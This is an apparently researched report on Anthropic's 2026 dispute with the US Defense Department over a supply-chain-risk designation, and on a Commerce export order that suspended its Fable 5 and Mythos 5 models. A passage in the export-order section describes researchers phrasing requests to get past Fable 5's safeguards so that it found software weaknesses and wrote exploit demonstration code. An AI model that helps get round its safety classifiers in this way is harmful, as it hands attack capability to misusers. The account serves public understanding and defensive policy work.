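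In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Anthropic also worried that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that "lawful" was therefore too weak a limit.

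Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger or as a necessity. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

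In a Truth Social post on the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it, such as the military, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal letters, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic the next day. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before applied such a designation to an American company. Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March.

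### The ban Hegseth announced and the ban the law allowed

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because the department had designated it twice, under two laws that different courts review.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| The risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
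| What the department can exclude | Products for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons | A wider range of products and services, including those with embedded information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

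Both letters were narrower than Hegseth's post, applying only to the department's own purchasing, including the work its contractors do for it. Mayer Brown advised that the resulting contract clauses did not stop a contractor from using Claude in its other work or from having a commercial relationship with Anthropic. Amodei likewise read the notice as covering only Claude's use as a "direct part of" military contracts.

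Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so under a literal reading of the post they would have had to stop reselling Claude, which brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. They would also have had to stop renting Anthropic most of the computers it uses. The letters put a much smaller market at risk. Even if the department had spent the whole $200 million evenly over two years, the yearly amount would have been about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026.

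The government later conceded in court that Hegseth's wider ban had no basis in any statute. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and the government's lawyers would not agree to an order blocking it. Judge Lin pointed out that the department could have enforced the ban informally by giving future contracts to companies that had dropped Anthropic. A contractor that relied on the narrow legal reading could therefore have lost business even if it was right about the law.

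### What customers could still buy

Microsoft said within days that its lawyers had studied the designation and that the company could "continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Claude stayed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub and Foundry, so office workers at businesses such as banks and supermarket chains would have noticed no change. On 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, an agent it had built around Claude.

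The decision was easier for Microsoft because its US government customers already could not use Claude in Copilot, so it had little to remove from its office software for the department. Microsoft also had a strong reason to keep its relationship with Anthropic, which had committed to buying computing on Azure.

Amazon and Google increased their investments in Anthropic that spring and began long-term computing contracts with it. They would have been very unlikely to do this if they had expected to have to cut Anthropic off.

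Defence contractors reacted differently. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's and the department's direction and look to other language model providers. It expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier for any part of its work. Lockheed had strong reasons to reassure the Pentagon and its own shareholders, so its statement is only modest evidence that changing models is easy. But it shows that one of the largest contractors chose not to test the narrow reading of the law.

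FASCSA's contract clause covers products from a banned source that a contractor supplies to the government or uses "during contract performance". So if an engineer at a smaller company used Copilot to draft a maintenance report for the air force, and Copilot routed part of the job to Claude, the company would probably have to report this to the department within three business days of finding out. It would then have ten business days to explain how it would fix the problem. Mayer Brown told contractors to make an inventory of everywhere they used Anthropic's products in government work, which is hard to do for a model inside someone else's software, particularly when the software chooses the model.

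The legal ban covered only work under the defence contract. In March, however, Microsoft's Claude setting still applied to a whole tenant, so an administrator at a contractor with defence and civilian divisions had to switch Claude off for both or leave it on for both.

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude fastest because the president's order covered them directly. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked Claude the day the order was issued. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services asked employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

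The military needed longer, and its chief information officer gave each part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. O'Brien and Toropin described Claude as widely embedded in military and national security platforms, and the war with Iran began just after President Trump's post. The post threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out, even though the government had just called the company a danger to the troops.

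OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified military systems within hours of the president's order. The company said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the agreement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The speed of the announcement suggests that the department had little trouble finding another seller. How quickly OpenAI's models could take over Claude's work is less clear, since each new model needs testing before operational use.

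### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. A version of this fear is realistic for most of the products in which businesses use Claude, because Anthropic runs the safety classifiers and can cut off an account.

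Once Anthropic gives Claude Gov to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. It also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring program scores the prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic does not receive the scores. The usage policy is only a contractual promise, and Anthropic has no technical way to enforce it. The government offered no evidence against any of this, and by the summer its lawyers had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

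The government argued instead that Anthropic could hide something in the next version of Claude. This is a better argument, because nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do. The department and its cloud providers test each version before adopting it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Judge Lin replied that the same is true of every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

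A supplier's safeguards can obstruct a government customer without any bad intent, as happened in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. An agency that studies dangerous diseases naturally asks questions that a filter against biological weapons might block. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The government cited the incident against Anthropic in court, though nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic handled it.

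### Where the litigation stands

Judge Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, while the California case continued. That designation had been in force for only about three weeks. The department could still stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, which has been in force since March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the courts managing the supply of vital AI during a war.

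On 27 August Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Congress had written section 3252 to deal with covert sabotage, not open disagreements about contract terms. The department had also broken its own procedures. The law requires it to consider less drastic measures, but its records described none. Michael had written the risk assessment himself, although the rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

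Michael then announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Judge Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that a supplier can be a risk under this law even if it has no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

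The two courts disagree about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Judge Lin concluded that it had wanted to make an example of a critic. Her evidence includes a memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an email he sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying of the contract, "I think we are very close here." These documents make it hard to believe that the department feared sabotage. They fit better with the majority's account, in which the department was using the designation to get the contract term it wanted, though the references to the press suggest that Anthropic's public statements mattered too.

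Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work that the designation covers, but Hegseth's wider ban has no legal force.

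### A veto over the buyer, or a right to refuse

The department's best argument is about what a military needs in an emergency. Michael said in a sworn declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer with drones approaching a base would have to wait for a private company to answer the phone before the defence could fire. No elected official chose that company, and its view of acceptable use may differ from what the law allows.

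An incident in January 2026 added to the department's doubts. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record say the contractor was Palantir, a data analysis company, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic described the episode as a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Nobody has established what the executive asked, but a buyer with lives at stake might reasonably worry about any question from a supplier over how its product was used.

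Testing today's model does not settle the matter either, because the department needs new versions to keep up with its enemies, and Anthropic's training shapes what each one will refuse. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May: "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

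This is a very good case for buying a different model. Anthropic accepted that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Judge Lin also assumed that the department could choose its own vendor. But the argument has to justify the additional penalty, and it is a weaker case for that.

Subcontractors are the best justification for doing more than letting the department's own contract with Anthropic lapse, because Claude may still reach the department's systems inside another company's product, as it did through the platforms that supplied Claude Gov. Judge Lin answered that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers that the government has barred, and that Michael's memorandum did not mention this concern. However, the rule she cited has an exception for commercial off-the-shelf products, and a model sold to anyone with a cloud account might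 qualify. The department could still have added a contract clause forbidding Claude in particular systems. The majority allowed it to make "a clean break" because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and expensive.

Anthropic's case rests on knowledge as well as conscience. It built and tested Claude, so it was in a good position to judge that the model could not yet be trusted to decide whom to kill. An engineer who refuses to certify a bridge for heavy lorries is not trying to run the road network, and a customer who disagrees can go to another engineer. But if the customer can also stop the first engineer from working for others, engineers will start certifying bridges they have doubts about.

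In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar argument, writing that any company that replaces Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" the government disliked.

The majority's reading is broad. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and most have policies that forbid some lawful uses. If this counts as manipulating a product to deny its function, the department could designate almost any of them, including OpenAI, which sought protections like Anthropic's. Anthropic's willingness to lose the contract over its refusal distinguishes it from its competitors much more than the refusal alone.

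Anthropic can reasonably refuse to sell Claude for a task, but the department would have a much stronger complaint if Anthropic sold Claude for one purpose and then withdrew it in the middle of an operation because it disapproved of how things were going. The same is true for a hospital or a power company that has built Claude into its daily work. These customers need to know the forbidden uses before they sign, and they need enough notice to replace the model if the rules change. Anthropic behaved well on this point, because its two prohibitions had been in its terms from the beginning and it was the department that asked to change them.

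### Losses and spillover

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Both figures were forecasts, and Judge Lin stopped the ban after 27 days. In April the D.C. Circuit found that the extent of Anthropic's financial harm was "not fully clear", according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

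The losses Anthropic could document were smaller. More than a hundred business customers asked it what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations for government contractors told the court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies that had to rebuild products for the government. Their brief supported Anthropic, and the part Judge Lin quoted includes no figures.

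The dispute also brought Anthropic customers. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, and Claude became the most popular AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Consumers who admired the company's stand could not replace the cloud companies, but the publicity may have made up for some of the lost government work.

Anthropic's total revenue shows no sign of lasting damage. It was higher in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year. Judge Lin was right to give little weight to growth after her injunction as evidence of what the blocked measures would have done. But the FASCSA designation was in force throughout, so the figures show that Anthropic could grow very quickly while excluded from Pentagon contracts. They can't show whether it would have survived losing its cloud suppliers. Investors who bought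 its shares in November, eight weeks after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, evidently did not expect it to lose them.

One case cannot show how often a government penalty will spread from one market to others, and several circumstances here favoured Anthropic. The most important companies selling its models had large investments to protect and lawyers who could review the letters the same week. A court intervened within a month. The customers who kept Claude mostly worked outside the defence sector. A small software company with one Pentagon contract and one lawyer on call would have had a harder choice, and if it had switched models, it might never have told anyone why.

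In the autumn, companies could still avoid Anthropic's products out of caution where the designation did not require it, even though its legal scope had not grown. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had left contractors more uncertain. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Doing so may be sensible for a company that depends on defence work, because another lab's model will usually do the job nearly as well, and a single forgotten use of Claude could put a contract at risk.

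## The June 2026 export order that switched off Fable 5

In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. The order lasted 18 days. Its effect was much wider than that of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which covered one department's purchasing. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so most products built on Claude kept working, some with a weaker model than their users had chosen.

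### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5, whose safety classifiers blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations, mainly members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft began selling Fable 5 through their clouds the same day. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

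Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) uses interviews with people on several sides to reconstruct what happened next. On Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An Anthropic source told Axios that the call came at 1 p.m. Eastern time and included no details of the threat. An official said the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, which would still have given the company less than a day's warning.

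Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It was an is-informed letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests arrived. An account usually includes an email address and a payment method, neither of which establishes citizenship. When Claude runs inside another company's product, Anthropic may not know who typed the request. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company therefore had to disable both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

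Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday for talks, which had ended without agreement by Tuesday. Tech Jacks Solutions then reported that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks, but later withdrew the claim as unverified.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the controls. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. By then the government was relying mainly on its trust in particular organisations, since it no longer excluded their employees for being foreign. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

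### Treating remote access as an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to a German colleague in the same office, the company may need a licence. To apply this rule to Fable 5, the Commerce Department had to assume that the model was controlled technology and that using it over the internet counted as receiving it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why both assumptions were new.

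Fable 5's users receive its answers but not a copy of its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Software companies relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the department's website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Lawmakers would have little reason to propose this if the department already had that power.

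The other assumption was doubtful too. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as a missile part. Lutnick did not say in his letter what item Fable 5 was needed for. An earlier rule on AI exports, issued in January 2025, controlled the weights of certain models but not the models themselves, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it.

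Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing this. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners everywhere. The firm called this use of the regulation unprecedented.

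Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, so the order also raised a First Amendment question. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order worried other developers and their customers. If the legal theory behind the order is right, the department could require a licence for many cloud services that foreigners use, particularly security tools that find weaknesses in software.

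In theory, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running by applying for licences. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that these would have had to cover every foreign national who used the models. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so licensing was impractical.

### What happened on each platform

Anthropic's decision reached the cloud companies within hours. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Amazon posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that Foundry and GitHub Copilot lost the model at the same time. A customer that had arranged to buy Fable 5 from two clouds still lost access, because the same decision cut it off on both.

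| Service | During the order | Return of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | Off from the evening of 12 June | 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | Suspended on 12 June; older Claude models stayed | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | Off in all regions; older Claude models stayed | Working by at least one route on 1 July |
| Microsoft Foundry | Off; older Claude models stayed | Soon after 1 July |
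| Google Cloud | Off; older Claude models stayed | Soon after 1 July |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Preview in Cowork withdrawn | No return announced in July; Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September |

GitHub Copilot users could still choose Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. GitHub had made Fable 5 an option for business customers only three days earlier, and few companies can have come to depend on it in that time. The damage would probably have been much worse if the order had come six months later or had covered every Claude model.

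Office workers had even less access to lose. Microsoft 365 Copilot offered Fable 5 only as an optional preview in Cowork and, for a few customers, in Excel and PowerPoint, according to the notice itelio copied. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026) describes the model as removed but notes that Microsoft had not confirmed a permanent removal. It summarizes a consultant's commentary, so it is weak evidence about the details. Microsoft announced several other models for Copilot in July, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so its relationship with Anthropic evidently continued as before.

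On 16 June, four days after the shutdown, Microsoft began offering a choice of models in Cowork, which until then had run only on Claude. Foley (2026) reported the change in *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* without linking it to the order. Adding another lab's models to an agent takes longer than four days, so Microsoft must have started earlier. Still, the change made Cowork less vulnerable to any similar order.

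On 29 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Microsoft made Claude generally available in Foundry and promised customers "true frontier model choice" (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026). The claim was fair for the older Claude models, but customers who wanted Anthropic's best model had to wait for the government.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave 1 July as the return date for the company's own services and said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds would follow as quickly as possible. Some other platforms had the model back the same day. GitHub announced on 1 July that Fable 5 was working in Copilot again. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a successful request through Amazon's American data centres at 06:50 UTC that day, though two other ways of reaching the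 model on Bedrock still failed. Amazon had launched Fable 5 in Virginia and Stockholm, but on 1 July the active regions included Ireland and Tokyo and left out Stockholm. Software set up on 9 June could therefore have failed even after the model came back.

### Fallback models and what customers did

Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, usually replaced Fable 5. Anthropic had already designed Fable 5 so that Opus 4.8 would answer when a classifier blocked a prompt, and AWS charged the lower Opus price for those answers. But that arrangement was meant for single blocked requests, not the loss of the whole model. The State of AI, a minor outlet, reported that tasks already under way began to fail while new requests moved to Opus 4.8. Its account is plausible because a long task may depend on work that the first model has half finished.

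Some integrators switched their customers over automatically. Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, moved every customer's agent from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. After 1 July, the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 until a customer changed them back. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Cosmic reported no downtime. It counted the switch as a success, which it probably was for writing web pages. But the lack of downtime shows only that the agents kept producing answers, and Cosmic's account does not compare the quality of those answers before and after the switch.

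An integrator can also refuse the request and let the customer decide what to do. LLM Gateway, which passes requests to many labs' models, did this when it suspended Fable 5 over what it called a usage-policy matter with Anthropic, which may have been separate from the export order. Its customers got an error saying the model was no longer available. An error is a nuisance in a writing tool, but it is safer than switching models when a hospital or bank has approved one particular model for a task.

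The research firm Gartner similarly told companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback and to choose a replacement for each task according to its risk. It said work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour should stop until the company had approved a replacement.

Many companies first had to find out where they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check internal tools, sales software and any integration that automatically adopts the newest model, which could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone at the company choosing it. The law firm also warned that moving to another model might breach a promise to a customer or require a new regulatory review, and suggested recording when access stopped and which model replaced Fable 5.

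One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. It is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and it employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that it could never recover the ground it lost to competitors while the model was off. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act.

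"Existential" is a strong word for the loss of a model that had been on sale for three days, especially when Opus 4.8 was still available. Legion's better point was that the order harmed a company that had done nothing wrong, whose Canadian staff had no apparent link to any threat, and which had no part in the talks that would decide when its product worked again. The government ended the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of the reason for an emergency court order but did not settle whether the department had the power to impose the controls.

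### Amazon's report to the government

Amazon invested in Anthropic, supplied it and competed with it. When a warning from Amazon's chief executive led to the shutdown, people inside and outside Amazon wondered whose side the company was on. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking their employer had "snitched".

Two sources familiar with Amazon gave an innocent account of the company's role. They said Amazon's researchers found the flaw while testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. By their account, Jassy mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy did so that day, and also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every lab's best models were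 a concern.

According to Axios, Amazon acted more deliberately, sharing an urgent report with officials on Thursday night. Axios also reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon would not discuss the conversations, saying only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks.

Sabotage is an unlikely explanation, because Amazon had already invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and planned to invest more, as GeekWire noted. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a government ban on its best product could have spoiled the sale. Amazon also lost a product that its own customers had started paying for. Amazon had some reason to welcome a setback for Anthropic, since it had also invested in OpenAI and sold competing models, but a few weeks of extra sales of other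 models would have been tiny compared with the value of its stake in Anthropic.

Self-protection is a more believable mixed motive. If criminals had used Fable 5 through Bedrock to attack a bank, reporters and regulators would have asked what Amazon knew. Amazon also sells cloud services to the government and benefits when officials regard it as frank about risks. Neither motive is dishonourable or requires a wish to harm Anthropic.

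Amazon deserves more criticism for how it handled the report than for its motives. Security researchers usually give a product's maker time to fix a flaw before they tell anyone else, and Anthropic had at most two days. Jassy must also have known how bad relations were between Anthropic and the administration, although there is no evidence that he expected an export order. Amazon kept selling Fable 5 until Anthropic asked it to stop. If Amazon had thought the danger immediate, it could probably have paused sales first.

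On the evidence, Amazon looks much more like a responsible investor that chose a clumsy channel than a competitor looking for an advantage. It later helped Anthropic and the government review the finding. However, most of the detail comes from people close to Amazon, and internal messages could change this conclusion.

### How serious was the flaw?

The basic facts are not in dispute. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses by how they phrased their requests, though its safeguards should have stopped it from doing so. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness.

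When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest. An American export order could not stop foreigners from using a Chinese model, so blocking Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from them.

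Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity and once worked at Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). She told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings justified. The researchers had asked what people defending a system would ask, and a model that refused such questions would be much less useful to defenders. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, argued that criminals ignore export rules and that the government should focus on making systems harder to attack.

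The government argued that someone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards may reach Mythos, which Anthropic itself had described as too dangerous to release widely, while someone who gets past GPT-5.5's safeguards reaches only GPT-5.5. An official told Axios that other models did not meet the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models failed to persuade the administration because officials were less concerned about what Amazon's researchers had extracted than about what someone else might extract later.

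Officials also had other reasons for distrust. Herrera and Nolan summarise Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5's launch. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off the telecoms company's access when asked. Nolan (2026) also lists worries about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes of the order.

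Anthropic's public warnings gave the government some of its best arguments for the order. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution, but called it "cartoonish" either way.

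Anthropic has the better evidence about the flaw. It named the models it tested, while the government never published a technical case. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the department's experts disagreed with the basis for its order. But Anthropic's tests covered only the weaknesses in Amazon's report, so they cannot rule out that a patient attacker could have got further by the same route.

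Even if the government was right to worry, nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. Under the order, an American criminal could have legally used Fable 5, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not, and it lost access while it was testing the models for dangers.

A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw. A pause of a few days with notice might have disrupted customers less than the 18-day shutdown, which came without notice. But Anthropic expects people to find minor flaws in Fable 5's safeguards regularly, and a lab that withdrew its model each time would be an unreliable supplier.

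### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, to report serious flaws and misuse quickly, and to set aside computing power for government tests. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) described this formal relationship as a condition of restoring Fable. Lutnick wrote that two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is a looser standard than any technical test. Anthropic had a strong reason to agree. Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the possibility of another shutdown could have scared investors away from its share sale.

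Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score flaws in a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how much the flaw adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first two, since weaker models could do the same narrow tasks. It would score high on the third, because the technique took little skill. The scale could therefore have made the argument in June clearer, but it might not have ended it.

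After the order, the new classifier blocked more harmless requests to Fable 5. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably safe, so that an attacker who got slightly past the safeguards would still get nothing dangerous. It had already made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a routine debugging request triggered the classifier, Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

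Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. (Ng sits on Amazon's board, as the article discloses.) Anthropic acknowledged the coding problem and promised to improve the classifier. The new classifier is a less likely cause of the biology complaints, because it targeted a cybersecurity technique and Fable 5 had restricted biology from the start. Users had only three days with the original version, so some may have first encountered the biology limits in July.

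Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told developers who reach Fable 5 through the cloud company Vercel that only the model's classifiers had changed, not the model. Zheng advised them to set up fallback models in case routine coding requests were blocked. The distinction made little practical difference to companies that built Fable 5 into their software. A company that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June and approved it for repairing code needed to test it again, because the product sold under that name now passed some of that work to Opus 4.8.

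### Later releases and foreign customers

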